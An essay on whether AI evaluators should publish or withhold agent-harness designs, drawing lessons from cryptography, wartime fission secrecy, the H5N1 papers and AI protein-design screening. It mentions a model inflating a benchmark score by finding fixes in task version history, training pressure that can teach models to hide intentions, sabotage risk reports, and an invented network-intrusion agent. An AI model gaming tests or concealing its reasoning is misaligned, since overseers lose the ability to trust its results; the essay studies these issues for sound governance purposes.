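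Anthropic revealed more about a second attack, on a weakened form of AES, the world's most widely used cipher. It released the model's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea and printed several of the researcher's prompts with their typing errors. The prompts are mostly encouragement. Claude had insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. The researcher told it that models need a lot of prompting because they assume such problems are impossible, and Claude then rewrote its own harness to look for new ideas. This is a useful design detail that can be stated in one sentence.

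Readers needed more help with the AES result. It speeds up an attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds by 200 to 800 times, but the attack still requires far too much computation to be practical. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking that the result was correct. The released reasoning shows how the model came up with the idea, but experts still have to check the mathematics separately.

### Proving a result without publishing the method

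Unlike HAWK, which had no users to protect, elliptic-curve cryptography secures web traffic, software updates and cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google and other institutions, estimates how large that computer would have to be. The team found two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for the attack. One needs 1,200 error-corrected qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and 90 million operations of the most resource-intensive kind. The other needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million of those operations.

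Google's quantum team had previously published its circuits in full. This time, it withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. The proof works in three steps:

1. The team wrote a public program that takes a circuit and tests it on 9,000 additions of points on the curve. This kind of addition accounts for most of the attack's cost.
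2. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the team couldn't pick inputs that its circuit happened to handle well.
3. The team ran the program on its secret circuit. It then published a digital fingerprint of the circuit and a proof that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed.

A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have a 0.99^9000 chance, or about 5 × 10^−40, of passing all 9,000 tests. An attack needs the circuit to work only on most inputs, so this is ample evidence. The proof reveals the general type of circuit and one standard shortcut, but earlier researchers had used both.

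The proof does not cover Babbush and colleagues' estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes if it had already done part of the calculation. That estimate depends on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge for themselves. An agent's test score would be harder to verify with this kind of proof, because it depends on a large model's behavior rather than a short calculation.

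Babbush and colleagues justify the secrecy by comparing their result to flaws that take a long time to fix, which security researchers often delay publishing. Replacements for elliptic-curve cryptography exist, but moving to them will take years. The team thought people still needed to know the resources an attack would need, because those who overestimate them may move too late. They also worried that an estimate without evidence could cause unjustified panic about cryptocurrencies.

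### What a deadline for agent designs would wait for

Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a vulnerability before it is made public. But if an evaluator finds a better way to manage an agent's memory, there is nobody to report it to and nothing to repair. Even the developer of a closed model could do little to stop people from using the method, since they can use it with an open model.

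Security researchers have precedents for flaws that are hard to fix, but none quite fits this case. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to standards, and Project Zero once waited 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. In both cases, a fix was on its way. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it will never fix a flaw, the team publishes the details because it has nothing left to wait for. An evaluator who treated a harness improvement as a flaw that is hard to fix, rather than one that will never be fixed, could cite the longer delays to keep it secret forever.

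A software flaw endangers people who run that program, but an update protects them, and attackers lose interest in the flaw as more people install it. A better agent harness may work against many programs, including ones not yet written, and no update removes the danger. The harness becomes less useful to attackers only when stronger models or better harnesses replace it.

These differences don't all favor secrecy. A working attack on a program has few uses besides attacking it or fixing it, while most harness improvements help with ordinary work and with defense. The rules of computer security also don't address ARC Evals' main concern in 2023, that publishing a design might speed up AI progress. Vendors' deadlines are meant to limit attacks, and patching doesn't make faster AI progress safer.

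Delaying publication would help in much the same way in one situation, where an evaluator's new harness enables a widely available model to break into systems that it couldn't break into before. The evaluator could run the agent on important software, report the flaws it finds, and publish the design later. No patch can undo the publication of the design, but developers could fix the individual flaws first. Anthropic did something similar with a whole model when it restricted access to Mythos Preview and used it to find flaws for others to repair.

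But the evaluator couldn't sensibly wait until maintainers had fixed everything. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months for a fix to travel from a private report to a large organization's computers, and few of the flaws it studied had a public fix at all. Other people may also find the same harness improvement in the meantime. If that happens once every 60 days on average, a 90-day delay gives defenders a head start of

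60 × (1 − e^(−90/60)) ≈ 47 days

on average, and a 30-day delay gives them about 24. Tripling the delay only doubles the head start.

A fixed deadline on a withheld harness would still be useful because it would put pressure on the evaluator, whereas Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on vendors. ARC Evals said in 2023 that it might release its material later but set no date for deciding. With a date, an evaluator would have to give a new reason to keep a design secret for longer.

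## Comparison with biology and nuclear physics

Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor who can fix the flaw. Nuclear physicists in 1940 and virologists in 2011 had no vendor to report to, and their most important findings were hard to state without revealing how to use them. They tried instead to restrict the information by agreeing privately among themselves and by cutting details from papers. More recently, a team studying AI-designed proteins gave its sensitive data to an outside organization, which decides who may see it.

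### The campaign to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared nuclear chain reactions before anyone knew how to start one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he had in mind wouldn't work, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

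In January 1939, Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and possibly a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought the cautious thing was to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare for it.

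By mid-March, the Columbia physicists had estimated that each split released about two neutrons, and Germany had invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but deferred to the majority, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists beyond the group also keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Several prominent British physicists supported the plan, as did a rival group in Washington, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

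The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris, whose team had just published its finding that fission releases neutrons. In April he cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then that he would publish. He believed in open science and thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. He also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for reactor research, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees. A news report had misled him into thinking the Americans had already published the important facts. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

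On April 22, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly warned their governments, and both countries began official research. One laboratory had in effect decided for all the others, as in the unilateralist's curse, though Joliot didn't know how many of them had agreed to wait.

American physicists achieved nearly complete secrecy only in the summer of 1940, while France was falling. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists read papers on fission before publication. The journals would eventually publish withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and the government took no part.

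Just before this, the *Physical Review* had printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists on the first step toward making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They published it because they hadn't seen how their work related to fission, not because they meant to defy anyone. An evaluator who publishes a harness change that looks routine may make the same kind of mistake.

### What one number was worth

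A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption low enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to work as a moderator. If Fermi had published the measurement, every other reactor builder would have learned which material to try. When Szilard asked him to withhold it, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

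Weart argues that publishing the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption might have changed the course of the Second World War. German physicists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they gave up on graphite, and they never obtained enough heavy water, the main alternative. If Weart is right, withholding the measurement may have kept Nazi Germany from building a working reactor.

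In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) doubt that Germany abandoned graphite because of a scientific error. They compared the wartime values for neutron absorption by pure carbon, in millibarns.

| Source of the value | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction, Germany, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, United States, April 1940 | 3.0 |
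| Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Germany, January 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Repeat of Fermi's measurement, United States, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

Fermi's secret number was therefore the one Heisenberg had already given the German army. (Errors in Fermi's experiment probably explain why he got so close to the modern value.) German physicists had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so Bothe's result left almost no margin.

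The Germans would still have learned something from publication, because a measurement is better evidence than a prediction. Bothe might have suspected sooner that impurities in his graphite explained his high value. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the graphite only a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it rejected graphite because it believed that making purer carbon was impractical.

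Germany also lacked the raw material. Its supply of American petroleum coke, the best feedstock for pure graphite, stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but then found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania, and the government took over a manufacturer's production to make 250 tons of graphite. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany's choice was rational.

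With an earlier warning, Germany might have started looking for better coke before the shortages worsened, but there is little reason to think the search would have succeeded. The secrecy also had a drawback, because British physicists too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice and might have used the measurement. The effects of Joliot's paper are better documented. News that a chain reaction might be possible started government programs, while withholding the carbon measurement probably made little difference to Germany.

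### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in humans. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government.

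Fouchier had already announced the basic finding at a conference, so the dispute was about the details. In December 2011, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It asked the journals to remove the information needed to repeat the experiments. The board thought the risk of deliberate misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health, and it worried somewhat less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work.

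*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes a statement in which the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still receive the sensitive details. Scientists watching for dangerous changes in wild bird viruses, for example, would need those details to know which changes to look for.

Nobody could arrange this kind of access. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to run one. Such an agency would have had to choose among applicants from many countries and keep the details from spreading. Official secrecy might also have damaged cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

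In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization, called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers, which had more information about how the viruses spread. In March, the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

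The board said that the research now looked less dangerous. Berns thought the failure to organize restricted access also influenced the vote. If the danger was lower, the board had corrected a mistake. But if Berns was right, some members may have voted for full publication because nobody had set up a way to restrict access, and their votes are weaker evidence that the details were safe to publish.

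The board could only give advice and had no legal authority to control the papers, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It also had little experience to draw on. It had quickly supported publication of a study that recreated the 1918 flu virus, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) recount in *Restricted Science*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that, before the H5N1 dispute, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of the risk of misuse.

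### AI-designed proteins and a third party

Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders so that customers can't easily buy the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. The Tech (2025) reports that they sent the new sequences to four DNA companies as a test, and that virtually all the sequences passed the screening. At a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

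Unlike the virologists, these researchers had found a fixable problem. They worked confidentially with screening companies and software makers, much as security researchers work with vendors. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that updated software could flag altered sequences much more reliably.

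Readers could learn from the paper that screening had failed and that the update helped. To check the result or improve on it, other researchers would need the redesigned sequences and the code, which could also help someone evade screening. The team gave this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit whose technical lead was one of the paper's authors. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews their requests. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer sensitive, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

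IBBIS does the job that no agency would take on in 2012. Its task is easier in one respect, because the people who most needed the material were a small group of screening specialists, many of whom had already helped with the study. Health officials monitoring bird flu around the world would have been a much larger and more varied group.

The secret may also have been less dangerous than the screening failure made it seem, because a redesigned toxin might pass the screening and still be harmless. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a laboratory with harmless proteins. It concluded that the design tools of the time couldn't reliably produce a protein that both worked and escaped detection, and that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money. Better tools could change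 this, which is a reason to restrict access for now and review the decision later.

### Who can stop a biology paper in the United States

A government agency that funds biological research has most of its power before the work begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties. A separate program regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous organisms and toxins, but federal policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded research.

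In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a germ or toxin more harmful, and called for new rules. By September, the deadlines for those rules had passed without any being issued (Reason, 2025). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) appeared in July 2026 and bans federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Wain-Hobson (2026) writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's are now prohibited.

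| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before funding | The federal agency, advised by an independent review body | Refuse the money or require a safer experiment |
| During the work | The researcher, the institution and the agency | Halt the work, and suspend or end the funding |
| Before submission | The agency, through the terms of the grant | Require precautions, such as warning the journal in advance |
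| At the journal | The editors | Ask for changes or reject the paper |

The policy gives no federal body a general veto over a finished paper. It says only that journals "should consider" special review procedures. The agency's funding penalty is more serious, since a researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years.

Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A federally funded team could therefore redesign a toxin on a computer, as Horvitz and his colleagues did, but would need review before trying to make it. The exemption would generally also cover a test in which an AI agent designs a pathogen only on a computer. The White House plans to convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

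The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the agency has issued guidance and the review body exists. Agencies had until mid-November to publish guidance, but in the second half of that month Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for it.

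### Where biology's rules have failed

The H5N1 review came too late to affect the experiments, although in 2007 the advisory board had proposed a system for overseeing such research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the board was still waiting for an official response when the dispute began four years later. The government's first general policy, issued in March 2012 just after the board reversed its advice, covered 15 dangerous organisms and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

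Later rules seem to have missed most of the research they were meant to cover. Under a stricter review system introduced in 2017, the US health department examined only four projects in seven years. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens, the category the system covered. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not reviewed.

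The definition of gain-of-function research also caused a public dispute. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the government had funded such research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior health official, insisted that it had not. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required special review.

Epstein also faults the 2024 policy, which the new one replaced, for omitting an earlier safeguard. That safeguard required researchers to show that a pathogen they wanted to create could plausibly cause a pandemic without their help, because otherwise a laboratory might create the danger it was preparing for.

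Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the new policy's restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. After fifteen years of revisions, biologists still disagree about which experiments are worth the risk, so AI evaluators have no agreed answer to adopt.

### How AI agents differ

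Biologists usually have to describe an experiment before anyone funds it, so reviewers have a proposal to assess. Evaluators, by contrast, often discover a harness improvement while working out why an agent failed. Even in biology, some researchers object that they can't predict what an experiment will produce. Epstein answers that reviewers must make a reasonable forecast, because waiting for the result would defeat the purpose of the review. Evaluators can make a similar forecast for some agent tests. A team trying to build the strongest possible hacking agent knows from the start that the design may be sensitive, whereas a team improving an agent's memory for office work has little reason to ask for a review.

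Grantmakers also have less leverage over AI. The US government can set conditions for biologists because so many depend on its grants, but the leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Conditions like Open Philanthropy's, which ruled out projects aimed mainly at better agent design, restrain nonprofit evaluators but leave the companies free to develop and publish the same designs.

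Journals also have less control over what gets published in AI, because many agent evaluations never go through an editor. In 1940, nearly every important American physics paper went through the *Physical Review*, so Breit could achieve a great deal by writing to editors.

Dangerous improvements to agent harnesses would be hard to list because few are specific to harmful tasks, whereas a government can name 15 organisms and toxins. The 2026 biology policy replaced its list with criteria based on what the research could produce. An equivalent rule for agents would cover any harness that gives a model a new dangerous ability. Evaluators can test for this by running the model with and without the harness.

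Biology has physical barriers that make secrecy less important. Someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, as a user of the chemistry agent Coscientist would. From July 2027, the United States will strengthen one of these barriers by requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. AI could weaken the skill barrier by giving beginners better advice, but so far it has not done so reliably. In a 2025 experiment, beginners did laboratory work with the help of language models. The models often gave them wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only thing holding them back, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

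A harness needs only a computer and access to a model. The nearest equivalent to screening DNA orders is an AI company's monitoring of its customers, which doesn't cover open models.

The number of steps between publication and harm also differs. After learning that graphite would work, a government still had to purify it by the ton, build a reactor, extract plutonium and design a bomb, and Germany failed at an early step. A criminal who downloads a hacking agent may be able to use it the same day. But since other people can often build a similar harness quickly, withholding one is likely to delay an attack much less than a shortage of pure graphite delayed a reactor.

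## Ways to publish results while holding back design details

Evaluators can still publish a good deal while keeping part of an agent's design secret. They have tried several ways of doing this, all of which have drawbacks for readers.

### Weighing what readers lose

Suppose publishing everything would bring a benefit *V* and do harm *H*. A method of holding back details keeps a share *k* of the benefit and removes a share *h* of the harm. Holding back is worthwhile only if the harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost:

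*hH* > (1 − *k*)*V*

The share *k* depends on whether readers can still interpret, check and act on the result, and the share *h* depends on how hard it would still be to rebuild the design.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing everything would bring 100 units of benefit and 30 of harm. An outline of the harness that keeps 80% of the benefit and removes half the harm loses 20 units of benefit to avoid 15 of harm, so publishing everything would be better. A trusted reviewer's statement that keeps 90% of the benefit and removes 90% of the harm loses 10 units of benefit to avoid 27 of harm, so withholding the details is worthwhile. But if publishing everything would do only 5 units of harm, the same statement would lose 10 units of benefit to avoid 4.5 of harm, and full publication would again be better.

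An invented case shows how the methods differ. An evaluator gives a public model in an ordinary harness 100 attempts at a dangerous task, breaking into a simulated company network. The agent succeeds 20 times. The evaluator then changes the memory tool, which the agent uses to save and look up notes, and the agent succeeds 35 times in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 3 to 27 percentage points, so the gain is probably real but could be small. At the measured rates, an attacker who can keep trying would need about 2.9 attempts per success instead of 5.

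The gain also might not be real. If the notes persist between attempts, the agent may be reusing a solution it has already found, and nobody could tell this from the two scores.

### Testing with a public harness

The simplest method is to use and name a harness that anyone can download, such as the ReAct agent in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework. Readers who have the tasks and the model can repeat the test, and there is no new design to leak.

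This method can make models look weaker than they are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own, partly because Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long programming tasks in a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples. Anthropic had published no results from a harness like that. METR didn't think this made the model dangerous, partly because the cost would be impractical, but readers who took the published scores as a ceiling may have underestimated it.

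In the invented case, the evaluator would publish only the 20% result. That figure is accurate for the ordinary harness, but the evaluator knows the model can do better. A regulator that required extra safeguards for any model that succeeded more than 30% of the time would wrongly exempt this one.

### Pooling results

ARC Evals pooled its 2023 results by reporting only how many of its four agents completed each task. When only one agent succeeds, readers can't tell which one, but a count of zero or four reveals every agent's result.

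An evaluator can instead publish only the best result on each task across all the models. Readers then learn whether any current model can complete the task, which is often what matters most. However, the best result tends to improve as the evaluator tests more models, even if none of them is better than the others. If each agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59% with four agents and 89% with ten. The evaluator therefore needs to report how many agents it tested.

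Pooling results across models does little to hide a harness, since a score reveals little about its design. It also makes the results harder to act on, because a regulator who knows only that one of four models is dangerous doesn't know which developer to contact.

Pooling works better in the invented case, where the evaluator could report 35% as the best result from two harnesses. Readers would get the more worrying figure without learning that a change to the memory tool produced it.

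### Describing the harness in outline

An outline can include a lot of useful information without revealing the design itself. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, the evaluators report that six researchers worked for eight weeks and that outside specialists spent another 120 hours developing adversarial prompts. Another example blanks out the dangerous parts of a sample question and answer, but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test.

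Their sample table of scores also separates the effect of the harness from the effect of spending more. The harness alone adds 5.3 points. Using a larger budget and taking the best of five answers raises the total gain to 16.4 points, so most of the gain comes from those two changes.

In the invented case, the evaluator could write that one programmer spent two days changing how the agent stores its notes. A regulator may care more about how long the change took than about the code, because an attacker could probably do the same work.

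But readers can also learn from that sentence which part of the harness to change, and a coding agent can quickly try many versions of a memory tool. Saying only that the evaluator "improved the harness" would be safer but less informative. An outline doesn't protect a method that fits in one sentence, as OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3 did.

### Delaying the design

Delaying publication makes sense if the harm from publishing falls faster over time than the benefit. A delay works best with a clear date or condition for release. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had one, but ARC Evals' redactions did not.

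The evaluator with the new memory tool could publish both scores immediately and promise to release the tool after six months, or sooner if a public harness reaches 35% with the same model. By then, the tool would give attackers little they couldn't already download.

A fixed release date can also be too early. After six months, there may be a stronger open-weight model that no company monitors, and the tool may help it more than it helped the original model. The evaluator should repeat the test on the best open-weight model just before the release. If the tool now raises the success rate from 0% to 30% on a harder network, the original reason for expecting little harm no longer holds.

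### Giving different readers different amounts

With tiered access, the public gets a summary while a regulator or vetted researcher gets more detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access a developer can give an outside evaluator, each including everything in the level before.

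| Level | Access to the model | Information about the agent | Information about internal tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading answers, including the chain of thought, with safeguards on or off | System prompt, tools and permissions | Brief statements about the results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training, and the probabilities of possible next tokens | Settings for tools, data access and sampling | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
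| AL3 | Full access to internal calculations | Harness architecture, including how it builds prompts and runs the loop | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Harness architecture and full transcripts appear only at the highest level. ARC Evals withheld much the same materials in 2023. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts could reveal harness methods, weaknesses in safeguards or information about specific pathogens. They think developers can achieve AL2 today and describe AL3 as more experimental. A developer can also mix levels, for example by giving deep access to the model but little information about its design.

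An evaluator could use the same levels to decide what to give a regulator. In the invented case, the public would get the two scores, and the regulator would also get the memory tool and the transcripts. The regulator could then check whether the agent had reused old solutions.

Extra information is of little use to outside evaluators who don't have time to read it. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

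Every additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. If twenty people have access and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass on what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms, and logs of who opened which file.

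METR designed its confidentiality rules mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key in 2026 that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A regulator that collected harnesses from many evaluators would be a more attractive target than METR.

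### Asking an outsider to vouch for the full version

An evaluator or developer can show the complete report to an independent organization and publish that organization's opinion of it. METR did this for Bowman and colleagues' report in 2025. It compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the redactions on four criteria:

- their general nature and extent
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them
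- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. METR agreed that the redacted material was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive.

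Only a few of the redactions affected METR's assessment. They concerned how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the details secret but recommended that it summarize them. The final report described the kind of information METR had received.

METR's questions also led to a correction that readers of the public version could not have prompted. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

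METR could not verify the estimates of computing power, and it interviewed only one employee to test Anthropic's written answers. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but made no changes.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how closely an outsider can check a developer's reasons for secrecy. METR examined five redactions from a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had justified one on public safety grounds, and METR thought it should also have cited operational security. Anthropic had removed another passage to protect intellectual property. METR found that the passage contained none, but accepted that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

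Checking redactions doesn't help much when the important evidence was never in the report. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked for comments on any redactions, although the argument relied heavily on private evidence. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out.

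METR saw the survey questions, which were worse than the summary suggested. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything from almost impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of outside evidence, but concluded that Anthropic's report didn't establish this. If Anthropic had used its right to veto the whole review, readers might never have learned about the problems with the survey.

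Reviews also take time, so people may have to decide whether to use a new model before the review is ready. METR began its 2025 review on August 20 and published it on October 28. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared on October 20 and November 5.

An easier but partial substitute is to list what was withheld. In a forum discussion of METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redacted material: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can ask about the listed items, but they still have to trust METR about the effect of the redactions.

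For the memory tool, a reviewer would need to vouch for the result as well as the redactions. Ideally, the reviewer would confirm that the evaluator counted the successes correctly, that notes didn't carry over between attempts, and that the change took about two days.

### Publishing outputs that readers can check

Some results need no reviewer because anyone can check the output. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Readers can confirm that the proof is correct without seeing the agent's prompts or transcripts and without trusting OpenAI.

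A correct proof does not show how much people helped the agent, what the work cost or how often the agent fails. Someone could publish one success and leave out many failures.

An outsider can fill some of these gaps by setting new problems. In hacking competitions, organizers often hide a secret string of characters in each target system, and contestants submit the string to show that their attack worked. A regulator could hide new strings in 100 copies of the simulated network, give the evaluator's agent a time limit, and count the strings it returns. If it returned about 35, the regulator would have good evidence of the success rate without seeing the harness or the attack. Resetting the agent's notes before each attempt would prevent it from reusing old solutions, though someone would have to check that no human was helping.

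Sharing the agent's answers so that others can check them keeps most of the value of publishing the results and reveals almost nothing about the agent's design. It works only for tasks whose answers are easy to check and safe to share. A plan for making a pathogen is neither, because experts would have to read it or test it in a laboratory, and the plan itself would be dangerous.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

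An evaluator could in principle prove mathematically that a secret harness scored 35%, much as Google's team proved that its secret quantum circuit worked, but an agent's score is much harder to prove in practice.

One reason is the amount of computation. Google's proof covered a fairly short calculation, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the UK AI Security Institute's network test used 73.1 million tokens. If a model used 100 billion parameters for each token (an invented figure), it would perform about 200 billion operations per token, and a run of that length could take up to roughly 10^19 operations. Producing a proof usually takes far more computation than the original calculation. Charnock and colleagues, who discuss these proofs as a way to give evaluators deeper access, think the tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

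The evaluator of a closed model doesn't have the model's parameters, so the developer would have to help produce the proof. The agent's commands run on other machines, so the proof would have to cover those machines too, or readers would have to trust a record of what the machines did. The evaluator could also run the test many times and prove only the highest score, unless it commits in advance to the tasks, the harness and the source of randomness.

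Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would establish only that the program produced the score. Claude Opus 4.6 found correct fixes in the version history of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, which inflated its score. Such a proof would have confirmed that score while hiding the transcripts that exposed the problem.

A secure enclave is more practical for some tests. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about which program it ran. Using an enclave takes much less computation than a proof, but readers have to trust the hardware. Charnock and colleagues note that current systems also require all the parties to be online at the same time.

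### What each audience would learn about the memory tool

| Method | The public | A regulator | A rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public harness | The model succeeds at least 20% of the time | The same, and it can repeat the test | Nothing new about harness design |
| Best result from two harnesses | Some harness reaches 35% | The same, but not how easily an attacker could match it | The score to aim for |
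| Outline | A new memory tool raised the score by 15 points | Also that the change took two days | Which part of its own harness to work on |
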